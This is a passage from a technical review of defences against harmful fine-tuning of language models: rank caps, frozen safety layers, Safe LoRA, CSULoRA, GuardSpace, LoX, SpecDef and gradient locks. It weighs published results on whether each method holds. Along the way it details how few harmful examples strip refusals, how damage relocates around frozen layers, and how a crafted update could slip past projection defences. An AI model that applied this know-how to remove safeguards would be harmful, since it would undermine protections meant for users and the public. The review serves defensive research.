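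When the model lacks the knowledge an attacker wants, a limit on adapter rank could plausibly stop the attacker before it stopped most customers. Someone who wants broad competence in a dangerous field has to teach the model far more than a company that wants polite replies in its own format. But a drug company teaching the model its chemistry, or a software firm teaching it a new programming language, needs the same kind of capacity as the attacker, so the limit would restrict them too.

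The limit would also be gradual, because adapters that reach their capacity keep learning more slowly, and repeated jobs can add more rank. An attacker who needs only a few specific protocols could fit them into a small adapter, since a few thousand words use very little capacity. Compute is unlikely to be the main obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data may be, and note that the harmless proxy dataset and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

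None of these experiments varied the rank while teaching a model knowledge that its developer had kept out of it, so the threshold is unknown. A hosting provider could still use the difference between the methods by making a low rank the default and asking customers who need a higher rank to explain what they are teaching. This might make it harder to teach dangerous knowledge through the service, with modest inconvenience to most customers, but it would not make refusals harder to remove.

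## Experiments that freeze safety-related layers or neurons

A provider could limit which parts of the model customers may train instead of capping an adapter's rank. It would identify the weights on which refusals depend, freeze them during fine-tuning, and let customers train an approved subset of the rest. This stops an attacker only if the provider finds the right weights and training the others can't bypass them. Researchers have done much better at finding these weights than at showing that freezing them is enough.

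### Finding the safety layers

Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, looked for the layers where a chat model starts to treat harmful and harmless requests differently. They studied Llama 3 8B, Llama 2 7B, Gemma 2B and Phi-3-mini. They put every question into a template that ends with the same text, so the model's internal signal at the last position before the answer starts out identical for every question. Any later difference must come from information the layers have taken from the question.

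They then compared the signals for pairs of questions, layer by layer. If $v_n^k$ is the signal after layer $k$ for a harmless question $n$, $n'$ is another harmless question and $m$ a harmful one, the gap at layer $k$ is the average over many random pairs of

$$\angle(v_n^k, v_m^k) - \angle(v_n^k, v_{n'}^k),$$

where $\angle$ is the angle between two signals. In the first few layers the gap was close to zero. It opened somewhere in the middle of each model, widened quickly and then levelled off. Three of the models have public versions from before safety training, and in those the gap never appeared, so safety training probably created it.

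The gap gives only a rough range of layers. To find where the range starts and ends, Li and colleagues multiplied the weights of candidate ranges by a number close to one and counted how many of 721 harmless but dangerous-sounding questions the model refused. Llama 2 refused 169 of them unmodified and 297 when the weights of layers 6 to 14 were scaled up by 15 per cent, more than for any neighbouring range they tried. The final ranges covered five to nine layers, or a sixth to a third of each model.

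Their method, Safely Partial-Parameter Fine-Tuning (SPPFT), freezes these layers and trains all the others. They tested it with three kinds of data without harmful requests: ordinary conversations, conversations in which every answer began by agreeing, and a mixture in which answers began that way only when the question contained a trigger phrase. The table shows the increase in the share of harmful requests the models were willing to answer, in percentage points, averaged over the four models.

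| Training data | Full fine-tuning | Safety layers frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations | 25.5 | 3.5 |
| Answers that begin by agreeing | 58.0 | 2.8 |
| Agreement only after a trigger | 57.9 | 4.4 |

Freezing an equally sized block of other layers did not help, so the benefit came from the choice of layers. The models also seemed to learn about as much with SPPFT as with full fine-tuning. On 500 held-out conversations, the two methods' scores for overlap with the reference answers differed by less than 0.04. However, the comparison includes no overlap score for the untuned models, so it does not show how much the models learned with either method.

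Li and colleagues also tested fine-tuning on openly harmful examples, and the protection weakened. They added 50, 100 or 200 harmful examples to 1,000 ordinary ones and measured the percentage of harmful requests that the tuned models answered.

| Harmful examples added | Llama 2, full | Llama 2, frozen | Phi-3, full | Phi-3, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 26.0 | 7.9 | 59.4 | 8.1 |
| 100 | 53.7 | 25.6 | 90.7 | 23.3 |
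| 200 | 93.5 | 68.3 | 98.8 | 78.8 |

SPPFT beat full fine-tuning in every row of the table, but an attacker who could get 200 harmful examples into the training file would still have removed most of the refusals. Li and colleagues assume that the provider's content filter would catch such examples and that the attacker doesn't know which layers are frozen. The second assumption matters less than it seems, because the provider's training run adjusts the unfrozen weights whether or not the attacker knows which they are.

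### Freezing individual neurons

Locking whole layers is a blunt restriction, and if safety depended on a few scattered weights, a provider could freeze only those. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, tried this on Llama 2 Chat. They gave each weight a score for how much the model's loss $L$ on a set of examples would change without it, which they estimated as

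$$I(W_{ij}) = \left| W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} \right| .$$

They calculated the score once on examples of refusals and once on ordinary instructions, and selected the weights that scored high on the refusals but not on the instructions. They call these weights safety-critical neurons, although each is a single number in a weight matrix. The selected weights made up about 3 per cent of the total. Deleting them raised the attack success rate from zero to over 90 per cent, while average accuracy on six general tests fell from 0.58 to a little above 0.5.

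Freezing the same kind of weights had far less effect than deleting them. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the 7B model on a few examples from Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions, while freezing a growing share of the weights, starting with those most important for safety. The table gives the attack success rate in per cent.

| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
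|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 91 | 94 |
| 19% | 40 | 91 | 94 |
| 48% | 34 | 91 | 94 |
| 67% | 23 | 85 | 89 |

With two thirds of the weights frozen, fine-tuning on a hundred ordinary examples still removed most of the refusals. Wei and colleagues suggest that training built new pathways around the frozen weights, which would be easy if the original mechanism occupied so little of the model. The setup may have been unusually harsh, since so few ordinary examples did so much damage, but the result is relevant to careless customers as well as attackers. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with their own data. When they froze neurons chosen by Wei and colleagues' method, in the same proportion as their safety layers, Llama 3 answered 44 per cent of harmful requests after training, the same as with nothing frozen. When they froze the safety layers instead, it answered 10 per cent.

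In *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, Li and Kim (2024) propose that safety training mainly teaches a model to choose between fulfilling and refusing a request, and that a small part of the network is enough for this. They removed neurons from safety-trained models to see which abilities suffered, then sorted the neurons into those that matter for safety, for usefulness, for both, and for neither. Those that mattered only for safety made up 1.3 or 1.4 per cent of the total. Unlike Wei and colleagues, they report that freezing the critical neurons preserved safety while the model learned new tasks.

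The two teams selected different parts of the network, which may explain why they disagree. Testing this would require running both selections on the same model and data. Even if Li and Kim are right, freezing could at best preserve the choice that safety training installed. When NC State, where both work, announced the paper, Li said that models need ways to keep re-evaluating that choice while they write an answer.

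### Training the layers that remain open

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test of freezing in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*. They attacked six chat models from four families, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using rank-16 LoRA adapters on the attention matrices. They trained the adapters on 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100 real harmful requests with compliant answers, taken from a public dataset, and ran each combination with three random seeds. The largest attack took about 75 training steps.

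Lee and colleagues first tested where in an attacked model refusal could still be restored. They ran the original model and the attacked copy side by side on the same text. At one layer, they replaced the attacked copy's internal signal with the original's at every step of the answer, then let the attacked copy's later layers process it as usual. Replacing the signal in an early layer had no effect. In later layers, refusal returned quite abruptly, and they recorded the shallowest layer at which it recovered to at least half its original level. In Llama 3.1 8B, attacked with 100 examples, this was usually around layer 15 of 32.

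Freezing the lower layers did not stop the attack when Lee and colleagues tested it. The attacked model's upper layers had still refused when they received a healthy signal from the lower layers, which suggested that a provider might only need to keep the lower layers healthy. Lee and colleagues froze every layer up to the recovery depth and repeated the attack on the remaining layers with 100 harmful examples. With 18 of Llama 3.1's 32 layers frozen, the refusal rate was 92 to 96 per cent before training and 0 to 1 per cent after. An attack with nothing frozen had reduced it to 0.

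The result was the same for the other five models. The table shows the range over three seeds, in percent. The last two columns show the share of answers that Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, rated unsafe after the attack.

| Model | Layers frozen | Refusal before | Refusal after, layers frozen | Unsafe, nothing frozen | Unsafe, layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 of 32 | 92–96 | 0–1 | 94–98 | 89–92 |
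| Tulu 3 8B | 16 of 32 | 99–100 | 0–3 | 89–94 | 53–74 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 17 of 32 | 99–100 | 0–2 | 84–94 | 49–72 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 21 of 40 | 99–100 | 0–1 | 89–95 | 23–63 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 32 of 48 | 97–99 | 0 | 92–98 | 65–84 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 40 of 48 | 91–93 | 0–1 | 87–96 | 70–86 |

Lee and colleagues also checked that their own choice of layers wasn't to blame. They froze the layer ranges that Li and colleagues had published for four models and fully fine-tuned the remaining layers, as SPPFT does. After 100 harmful examples, refusal rates were between 0 and 19 per cent, down from more than 92 per cent. Gemma 2B did best, at 12 to 19 per cent. Freezing an equally wide range elsewhere in Gemma 2B gave 4 to 15 per cent, so the choice of layers accounted for little of even that small benefit.

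Li and colleagues included harmful examples in their original evaluation of SPPFT, although Lee and colleagues describe it as limited to ordinary and backdoor data. The two sets of results are easier to reconcile than the papers suggest, because 200 harmful examples mixed with 1,000 ordinary ones removed most of the protection in Li and colleagues' test, and the later attack did not dilute its harmful examples.

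### Where the damage goes

Lee and colleagues repeated the rescue experiment after the attack on Llama with 18 layers frozen. Refusal now came back at layer 27 or 28 instead of layer 15. Training had made the upper layers produce compliance, whereas after the original attack they could still produce refusals. In the other five models, refusal also came back above the frozen layers, usually two to five layers higher.

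They varied the number of frozen layers on Llama to check that freezing caused the change in recovery depth. With only the first six layers frozen, the recovery depth stayed at 15, because the attacker could still train the layers it had used before. With 24 layers frozen, it moved to 29 or 30. Freezing more layers made the overall update smaller but more concentrated. When only the last four layers were trainable, the average change to each trainable matrix was more than 50% larger than in the unrestricted attack.

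This explains how researchers can correctly identify where refusal happens and still learn little about how to defend it. The rescue experiment describes one finished attack, in which the attacker had no reason to put the damage anywhere else. Freezing the layers changes which solution training finds. Wei and colleagues suspected the same weakness in their neuron experiments, and here it was measured inside the model.

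Lee and colleagues also tested how few trainable layers an attack needs to succeed. On four of the six models, refusal fell to between 0 and 13 per cent when the attacker could train only the last one or two layers. The exceptions were the two OLMo models. OLMo 2 13B with one trainable layer still refused 90 to 96 per cent of harmful requests and gave no unsafe answers. This is the study's best result for freezing, but the team did not measure whether a customer could teach that model anything useful by training a single layer.

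The first layers are just as vulnerable. When an attacker could train only the first four, refusal fell to at most 32 per cent on every model, and Llama Guard classified 50 to 95 per cent of the answers as unsafe. The published ranges of layers that SPPFT freezes all start at layer 6 or later, so an attacker could still train the first four.

In the same paper, Lee and colleagues tried repairing the weights after the attack instead of restricting training, but an adaptive attacker defeated the repair.

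### Why the two scores disagree

Freezing layers did not raise the refusal rate after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, but on all six models it lowered the share of answers that Llama Guard rated unsafe. On OLMo 2 13B, that share fell from about 92 per cent to between 23 and 63 per cent. Freezing the same number of layers at the other end of the model produced almost none of this reduction.

The refusal rate counts only fluent answers with a stock refusal phrase near the start, while Llama Guard uses both the request and the answer to classify the answer as safe or harmful. Lee and colleagues pooled 1,800 answers from the models with frozen layers and found that 535, or 30 per cent, contained no refusal phrase but were safe according to Llama Guard. In the unrestricted attack, the figure was 7 per cent.

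A review of these 535 answers found that only one was garbled and two thirds included a legal or ethical warning. A typical answer repeated the request and then commented on it. When asked for software to steal a company's data, one model replied that making such software was illegal and unethical. That reply is not a successful attack, but a search for refusal phrases does not count it as a refusal.

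Llama Guard's rating is closer to the attack success rate, which is what a provider should care about, but the defence as tested fails by this measure too. Before the attack, the models gave unsafe answers to at most 9 per cent of the requests. Afterwards, even with frozen layers, they gave unsafe answers to at least 23 per cent. On Llama, the model with the most detailed results, at least 89 per cent of the answers were unsafe with frozen layers.

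Freezing more layers looks better on this measure. When only the last four layers were trainable, Qwen 2.5 14B refused 1 to 3 per cent of harmful requests, yet at most 2 per cent of its answers were unsafe. Unsafe answers stayed below 30 per cent on Tulu and both OLMo models, but remained at 70 to 75 per cent on Llama. A provider could therefore find that leaving only the last few layers of its own model trainable blocks most of the harm from an attack of this size. But the attacks used at most 100 examples and three passes through the data, and only plain imitation training. Zhang and colleagues had already found on Gemma 2 that changing the training objective could make a failing LoRA attack succeed, so a somewhat stronger attack might also succeed here.

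### Protection against accidents

Freezing worked much better against small amounts of harmful data. Five harmful examples cut Llama 3.1's refusal rate to 0 to 5 per cent with nothing frozen, but it stayed at 91 to 96 per cent with 18 layers frozen. The protection still held at ten examples but had collapsed by twenty-five. At twenty-five examples, OLMo 2 7B kept 95 to 98 per cent of its refusals, and Tulu and Qwen kept between a fifth and three fifths. Yi's results were hard to interpret because freezing the same number of layers anywhere in the model protected it almost as well. OLMo 2 13B withstood the small attacks without any freezing, so it was not a useful test of whether freezing helps.

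A company that accidentally includes a few harmful examples in its fine-tuning data will usually have many ordinary ones too. Lee and colleagues simulated this by fine-tuning Llama on files of 100 examples, some harmful and the rest ordinary. To gauge how well the model had learned its task, they measured its loss on held-out ordinary answers, where lower is better. The untuned model's loss was 1.94.

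| Harmful share | Refusal, nothing frozen | Refusal, 18 layers frozen | Unsafe, 18 layers frozen | Task loss, 18 layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0–10% | 74–92% | 8–16% | 1.52–1.56 |
| 15% | 0–2% | 8–14% | 42–66% | 1.54 |
| 35% | 0–2% | 0–4% | 64–86% | 1.53–1.55 |

When 5 per cent of the training data was harmful, freezing preserved most of the refusals and barely affected how well the model learned the customer's task, given that the unrestricted model reached a task loss of 1.44 to 1.53. At 15 per cent, the model learned the task just as well but lost most of its refusals. An attacker can therefore get around freezing by including more harmful data, while a careless customer will often include too little to do so.

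It is unclear whether that line depends on the number of harmful examples or on their share of the file, because Lee and colleagues always used 100 examples in total. Li and colleagues' results suggest that the share matters too. With 50 harmful examples among 1,000 ordinary ones, their frozen models answered only about 8 per cent of harmful requests, although Llama 3.1 had lost its refusals to 25 undiluted ones. This comparison is only a hint, because the models, learning rates and training methods differed. Neither team tested anything like a customer's file of 10,000 examples with 500 harmful ones, or 5 per cent.

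For fine-tuning files with no harmful examples, the evidence comes mainly from Li and colleagues, who were testing a method they had designed. Their results on ordinary conversations are good, and Lee and colleagues' work doesn't contradict them. But Wei and colleagues found that freezing scattered neurons gave almost no protection even from ordinary data, so we can't assume that freezing any set of weights will work.

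A provider that lets customers train only approved parameters can therefore reasonably expect fewer of them to remove their model's refusals by accident, at least if it chooses whole layers and tests the choice on its own model. It should not expect this to stop a customer who wants the refusals gone. The restriction can't be enforced on open weights, but Li and colleagues still recommend it to people who want to keep a downloaded model safe while they tune it.

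The number of layers customers can still train will vary with the model. Lee and colleagues measured a recovery depth about halfway up Llama and more than four fifths of the way up Yi, so the same rule would leave 14 layers to train in Llama and eight of 48 in Yi. On Llama, the depth also increased with the size of the attack, from around layer 12 after five harmful examples to around layer 17 after a hundred, so a provider that tested its model with only a few examples could freeze too few layers.

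## Experiments that correct or block harmful updates during adapter tuning

When a provider freezes some layers, training can still change the other weights in any direction, and in Lee and colleagues' attacks that was enough to produce compliance. A provider can instead limit the direction of the changes. The customer may adapt any layer, but the provider removes the part of each update that seems to weaken refusals, either during training or afterwards. Unlike a rank cap, this can block the specific changes that remove refusals, but the provider has to know which directions matter for safety.

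### Projecting a finished adapter

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, proposed a simple way to find those directions, and later methods still build on it. Many developers publish both a base model, from before any safety training, and the finished chat model. For each adapted weight matrix, Safe LoRA subtracts one from the other:

$$V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{unaligned}}.$$

The columns of $V$ define a subspace, which is the set of all output patterns that combinations of those columns can produce. Safe LoRA treats this as the safety-related subspace. Once the customer's training has finished, it projects the adapter's update $\Delta W = BA$ onto the subspace, which keeps the part inside and discards the rest:

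$$\Delta W_{\text{new}} = C\,\Delta W, \qquad C = V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top.$$

Projecting every matrix would also discard much of what the model learned from the customer's data. Safe LoRA therefore replaces an update with its projected version only if the similarity between the two falls below a threshold. The correction needs no extra data or training.

The exact formula makes $C$ the identity matrix, so the projection changes nothing, if $V$ is a square matrix with some strength in every direction, as a weight change from ordinary training usually is. The exact version did restore safety in the team's test, so the matrices it computed were evidently not the identity, but the formula doesn't specify how weak a direction must be to be ignored. For their main results, Hsu and colleagues used a faster substitute, $VV^\top$ divided by the overall size of $V$. It favours the strong directions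 of $V$, but it also rescales the whole update by an amount that depends on $V$.

The experiments used rank-8 adapters on Llama 2 7B Chat. The task score is either GPT-4's rating of the model's MT-Bench answers, from 1 to 10, or the overlap between the model's summaries and reference summaries.

| Training data | Attack success, LoRA | Attack success, Safe LoRA | Task score, LoRA | Task score, Safe LoRA |
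|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 95.76% | 3.03% | 4.54 | 6.34 |
| 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples | 45.45% | 8.79% | 50.66% | 49.79% |
| About 50,000 ordinary instructions | 86.67% | 6.67% | 5.06 | 5.62 |

The first row is the most striking but the least informative, because the untuned model had an attack success rate of 3.03 per cent and an MT-Bench score of 6.31, so discarding the adapter would have given almost the same result. The second row is a better test, because the untuned model scored only 34 per cent on the summaries. Safe LoRA kept nearly all of the improvement and removed most of the damage by projecting about 11 per cent of the layers. The third row is relevant to careless customers, because the data contained no harmful examples for a filter to find.

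The method worked less well on Llama 3 8B. Hsu and colleagues had to project about 35 per cent of the layers, and the attack success rate on the mixed summary data fell from 20.6 to 10.3 per cent. Adding a few safe examples to the training file, an older defence, brought it down to 8.5 per cent. In all of these rates, any answer without a stock refusal phrase counts as a successful attack.

### Shrinking instead of cutting

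*CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) uses the same difference between aligned and base weights, but keeps only its strongest directions, enough to account for 95 per cent of its energy (the sum of the squared strengths). These directions define two safety-related subspaces for each matrix, one of input patterns that alignment made it respond to and one of output patterns that alignment made it produce. The method then splits an adapter's update into four parts, depending on whether its inputs, its outputs, both or neither lie in these subspaces.

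CSULoRA leaves the part that lies inside on both sides unchanged. It multiplies each of the other three by

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{1 + E/E_{\text{ref}}}, \qquad E_{\text{ref}} = E_{\text{in}} + 0.05\,E_{\text{total}},$$

where $E$ is the energy of that part, $E_{\text{in}}$ the energy of the fully inside part and $E_{\text{total}}$ the energy of the whole update. The formula comes from minimizing the change to the adapter plus a penalty on whatever lies outside. If an update consists of an inside part and one equally strong outside part, the outside part shrinks to about 52 per cent. If nearly the whole update lies in one outside part, it shrinks to about 5 per cent. The method finally compresses the result back to the adapter's original rank.

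The team trained rank-16 adapters on 19,000 examples of following precise instructions, mixed with 1,000 unsafe examples. Task scores come from IFEval, which checks whether answers follow instructions such as those about format or length.

| Model | Version | Attack success | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Untuned | 2.69% | 73.57% |
| | LoRA | 60.58% | 82.96% |
| | Safe LoRA | 62.12% | 80.89% |
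| | CSULoRA | 1.73% | 79.20% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Untuned | 2.50% | 76.50% |
| | LoRA | 48.85% | 84.42% |
| | Safe LoRA | 4.04% | 85.06% |
| | CSULoRA | 1.35% | 85.78% |

CSULoRA kept about 60 per cent of the improvement from tuning on Llama and all of it on Gemma. Safe LoRA protected Gemma but not Llama. These tests used the threshold in Safe LoRA's released code, and a lower published value made almost no difference, so a provider would probably have to tune the threshold for each model. CSULoRA needs no threshold, which is an advantage for a service that runs many jobs.

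The evidence is still limited to two small models and one random seed. The attack success rate comes from a search for refusal phrases such as "this is illegal", so a harmful answer that carries a legal warning could count as a refusal.

### Doubts about a separate safety subspace

Both methods assume that the difference between a chat model and its base model shows which directions matter for safety, but that difference also includes all the other changes that turned a text predictor into an assistant. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues call their subspace "only a proxy" that may be noisy, incomplete or mixed with directions unrelated to safety. They cite *Safety Subspaces Are Not Distinct*, a 2025 paper by Shah and colleagues, as questioning whether safety-related behaviour can be separated linearly in a model's weights or internal signals.

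A projection also ignores sign. Adding $-V$ to the chat model would turn it back into the base model, but this update lies entirely inside the subspace. Safe LoRA's similarity test would give it a near-perfect score, and CSULoRA would preserve most of it. Being inside the subspace therefore doesn't make an update safe. The two methods may have worked because ordinary harmful training mostly changes other directions, or because they shrink the whole harmful update. The published results don't distinguish between these explanations.

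Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, start from nearly the opposite idea, that fine-tuning weakens safety by counteracting the strongest directions of the alignment change. If so, the damage is inside the subspace that Safe LoRA keeps. They trained four versions of Llama 2 7B to be safe, with increasing amounts of data, and then tuned each on mathematics problems. The share of the total weight change that lay in the strongest alignment directions fell every time, and it fell further in the models that lost more safety. However, the share would also fall if the mathematics training only added changes in other directions, so this correlation doesn't show where the damage is.

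The sign problem matters most when an attacker can submit a finished adapter. With the base and chat weights both public, an attacker could design an update that the correction would preserve. A customer who only uploads examples has much less control over the update's direction. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows their method might get around it.

### Blocking changes while the adapter trains

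*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces GuardSpace, which uses harmful prompts to identify the internal signals that occur when the safety-trained model handles such requests, then prevents the adapter from responding to those signals. GuardSpace does not compare two versions of the model.

Before training, the team fed several hundred harmful prompts to the model and recorded the inputs $X$ to each weight matrix. From these they calculated a projector $P$ onto the null space of $X$, which is the set of directions in which the harmful inputs have no strength. The adapted layer then computes

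$$h = (W' + BAP)\,x,$$

where $W'$ is the frozen part of the weights. For a recorded harmful input, $Px = 0$, so the output is $W'x$ whatever the adapter has learned. If this holds at every layer, the signal reaches each later layer unchanged. That would remove the difficulty with protecting a direction in one layer only, where changes elsewhere can still weaken it.

GuardSpace also starts the adapter from the components of the original weights that contribute least to processing harmful prompts, rather than from zero, and freezes the other components. This starting point contributed little to safety. On a set of mathematics problems, removing it raised the share of unsafe answers from 3.6 to 5.2 per cent, while removing the projector raised the share to 52 per cent.

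The team measured safety by attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that drew answers a classifier flagged as unsafe. For Llama 2 7B Chat, this rate averaged 40.5 per cent after LoRA and 2.4 per cent after GuardSpace, the same as for the untuned model, across three tasks (judging sentiment, sorting news and solving mathematics problems). Average task accuracy was 67.5 per cent with LoRA and 69.8 per cent with GuardSpace. The next table shows results on the mathematics task as the harmful share of the training data grew. The untuned model solved 13.8 per cent of the mathematics problems.

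| Harmful share | Attack success, LoRA | Attack success, Safe LoRA | Attack success, GuardSpace | Accuracy, LoRA | Accuracy, GuardSpace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.8% | 8.8% | 2.8% | 24.6% | 26.0% |
| 5% | 40.8% | 22.8% | 1.2% | 27.2% | 28.6% |
| 10% | 56.0% | 36.0% | 3.6% | 23.8% | 28.0% |
| 20% | 60.0% | 40.8% | 2.4% | 24.6% | 24.4% |

Lee and colleagues found that freezing layers lost most of its protective effect when 15 per cent of the training file was harmful. GuardSpace still protected the model at 20 per cent, although it was tested on a different model and with different data. Its adapters also had rank 128, far above the rank limits that failed to protect refusals in other experiments. Limiting the direction of updates while allowing a high rank therefore looks more promising than limiting rank alone.

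The results on newer models are similar for safety but less clear for usefulness. After tuning on the mathematics task, Qwen 2 7B gave unsafe answers to 3.2 per cent of harmful requests with GuardSpace and 30 per cent with LoRA, and its accuracy was about the same with both. Gemma 2 9B solved 77 per cent of the problems before tuning and about 70 per cent after either method, so that comparison is weak evidence of how well a model learns a task with GuardSpace.

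The guarantee covers only inputs like those the provider collected. With 120 prompts to build the projector, Llama 2 gave unsafe answers to 24.8 per cent of the test requests, and the rate levelled off at 4 to 6 per cent with more than about 220. The projector is probably approximate even for the recorded prompts, because several hundred prompts usually contain more words than the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 2's signals. An exact null space might therefore be empty, and the method would have to treat small strengths as zero. An attacker who knew this would look for harmful training data whose internal signals differ from those of the provider's prompts. The team varied the amount of harmful data and the source of the provider's prompts, but did not report an attack designed around the projector.

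### Strengthening a model before release

Corrections to the adapter depend on a provider who applies them. When customers hold the weights, a defence has to be in the model already. LoX does this with the alignment change that Safe LoRA uses, by exaggerating its strongest part:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W_{\text{aligned}} + \alpha V_k.$$

Here $V_k$ is the alignment change $V$ reduced to its $k$ strongest directions, and $\alpha$ sets how much to amplify them. Perin and colleagues chose the smallest $k$ for which those directions alone restored the aligned model's safety. In their main model, a version of Llama 2 7B, six directions per matrix were enough, which fits the view that refusal is low-dimensional. With $\alpha = 1.25$, the attack success rates after fine-tuning were as follows.

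| Fine-tuning data | Without LoX | With LoX |
|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful examples | 63% | 9% |
| Examples that give the model a new identity | 84.3% | 42.3% |
| Ordinary instructions (Dolly) | 52% | 7% |
| Ordinary instructions (Alpaca) | 32% | 9% |
| Mathematics problems | 11% | 0% |

LoX reduced customers' accuracy on the mathematics task only slightly, from 37.1 to 36.5 per cent. Its protection was weaker in other versions of the experiment. When the original safety training used about a third as much data, LoX raised the identity attack's success rate from 69 to 81 per cent. On Mistral 7B, it lowered the attack success rate after Alpaca training by only three percentage points. Longer training also weakened the protection. After several passes of tuning on Dolly with a higher learning rate, the most helpful model gave harmful answers to 33 per cent of the requests with LoX and 60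 per cent without it.

LoX probably makes accidental loss of safety less common, but it doesn't block an attacker, who can train harder or reverse the edit. Perin and colleagues note that reversing it requires the unaligned weights, and that anyone who has those already has a model without safety training. This applies when the base model is public. The result with the smaller safety dataset suggests that a developer can't rely on LoX to make up for weak safety training.

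SpecDef, a method from Rosati and colleagues, disrupts the training process instead. Training steps must be smaller when the loss has higher curvature, which is roughly how sharply its slope changes as the weights move. SpecDef raises the curvature by multiplying the 25 strongest directions of a few weight matrices by a large factor, and it inserts extra layers that cancel the effect on the output. The model still gives nearly the same answers, and its scores on general tests changed by at most about a point, but ordinary training steps now move the weights much too far.

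With a factor of one million, harmful fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 8B collapsed within ten steps at every learning rate, and only 2 to 4 per cent of the broken model's answers counted as harmful. Without a defence, gpt-oss-20b loses its refusals to LoRA within a few hundred steps, but a factor of 10,000 made its training collapse too. Too small a factor can speed up the attack. With a factor of 1,000 and the lowest learning rate, the attack on gpt-oss-20b reached its target in about 16 steps instead of 580, although at least one run damaged the model's general ability to predict text.

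Rosati and colleagues prove that an attacker with enough knowledge can overcome their method, SpecDef, and restore fast training with an overhead that grows only linearly with the size of the model. Under their assumptions, the same limit applies to any defence that works by slowing convergence, including stronger versions of SpecDef. They recommend such methods for preventing accidental misuse, not as security against a determined attacker.

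They also found that older defences had looked stronger than they were because evaluators tried too few learning rates. TAR, one of these defences, kept a model from relearning biology knowledge for 510 steps at a very low learning rate but for only about 66 at a rate ten times higher. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues resisted longer than any of the older defences, for about 126 steps at the highest rate tested.

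SpecDef's main drawback for customers is that it interferes with all further training of the weights, whether the data is harmful or useful, so a developer who used it would also block legitimate customization.

### A lock inside an open model

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Immunity*, try to block learning only from harmful examples. In their proposal, the provider releases most of the weights for customers to train but inserts a small locked component after the last layer. During training, the error signal that determines how each weight changes passes back through this component, which stops it when the example looks harmful.

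For a signal $h$ leaving the last layer, the component computes

$$O(h) = (h\,W h^\top)\,h,$$

and a second piece then divides out the added factor, so the model's answers stay almost exactly the same. The provider builds $W$ from directions that are absent in a collection of harmful examples. For those examples $hW = 0$, and every term of the error signal contains $hW$, so nothing reaches the layers below. Exact zeros are rare in practice. The component therefore compares the size of $hW$ with the size of $h$ and lets the error signal through only above a threshold.

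The team tested Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B on three harmful datasets. Without a defence, fine-tuning raised the attack success rate to between 21.5 and 78 per cent. With the component, the rate stayed at its starting value of 1 to 7 per cent in all six cases. The gate passed all the harmless test examples in four cases, but only 79 and 69 per cent in the two that used the more varied BeaverTails data. Customers in those two cases would have been unable to train the model on between a fifth and a third of their harmless examples.

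The unchanged attack success rates are less impressive than they look, because the provider's collection already covered the attacker's training data and the provider had set the threshold to block the whole collection. If the gate blocks every example, the trainable layers don't change, and neither does the attack success rate. Data the provider has not seen is a harder case. Unseen harmful examples from the same dataset also tended to score lower than safe ones, which is encouraging. But Huang and colleagues found that when a small fraction of unfamiliar harmful examples got through, large enough updates could breach the gate, because these examples gradually changed the signals it relies on.

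Once someone downloads the weights, the lock works only if something stops them from altering it on their own computer. Huang and colleagues exclude such tampering from their threat model. They assume that deleting, bypassing, replacing or retraining the component takes far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning, and suggest that a provider might use encryption or fuse the component with neighbouring computations. Their experiments test the component itself, not its resistance to tampering. The assumption needs strong support because the component doesn't change the model's answers, so removing it would not reduce the model's abilities unless the provider had made the rest of the model depend on it. Secure hardware could enforce the lock, at least in niche uses.

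### What a hosted adapter-only service could use

Huang and colleagues note that their assumption is easier to satisfy in hosted fine-tuning, since the provider keeps the component on its own machines. There the gate would work much like a training-data filter, except that it would screen examples using the model's internal signals instead of their wording. The provider could loosen the threshold if the gate rejected too many harmless examples.

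Safe LoRA, CSULoRA and GuardSpace also depend on a hosting provider to apply them. A customer who holds the weights can train an ordinary adapter without the correction, which is why Huang and colleagues left such methods out of their comparison. In a hosted service, the provider can run GuardSpace during training or correct the finished adapter before anyone uses it. CSULoRA and Safe LoRA need the base and chat weights, which a developer has for its own models. The provider can apply LoX before fine-tuning because it doesn't change the fine-tuning method. SpecDef is a poor fit for a hosted service because it would disrupt the service's own training jobs.

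Limiting the direction of updates should also hold up better over repeated fine-tuning jobs than capping their rank. If a provider uses the same GuardSpace projector for every job, the updates have no effect on the recorded harmful inputs, either individually or added together. CSULoRA doesn't guarantee this because it leaves a little of the penalized part in each update, and its experiments corrected only one adapter per model.

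Of these methods, GuardSpace has the best published results for a hosted service, but they don't show that it would stop an adaptive attacker. Lee and colleagues' attacker got past both frozen layers and a repair of the weights, and the tests of GuardSpace, CSULoRA and Safe LoRA mostly used attackers who were unaware of the defence. A provider could test this itself by describing the projector to testers and letting them choose only the training file.

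GuardSpace also has a drawback that the published tasks don't measure. It is designed to keep the model's response to harmful-looking input unchanged, but some legitimate customers need to change that response. A company that wants a model to sort threats by severity or summarize abusive messages for its moderators would be training on the signals that the projector blocks, and the model might barely learn the job.

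## Services and devices that have accepted only adapters

Apple has offered customization through adapters alone on its own devices, and Cloudflare and Thinking Machines have done the same on their servers. Their reasons seem to have had little to do with refusals, and most of the protection in these products came from something other than the adapters.

### Apple's on-device adapters

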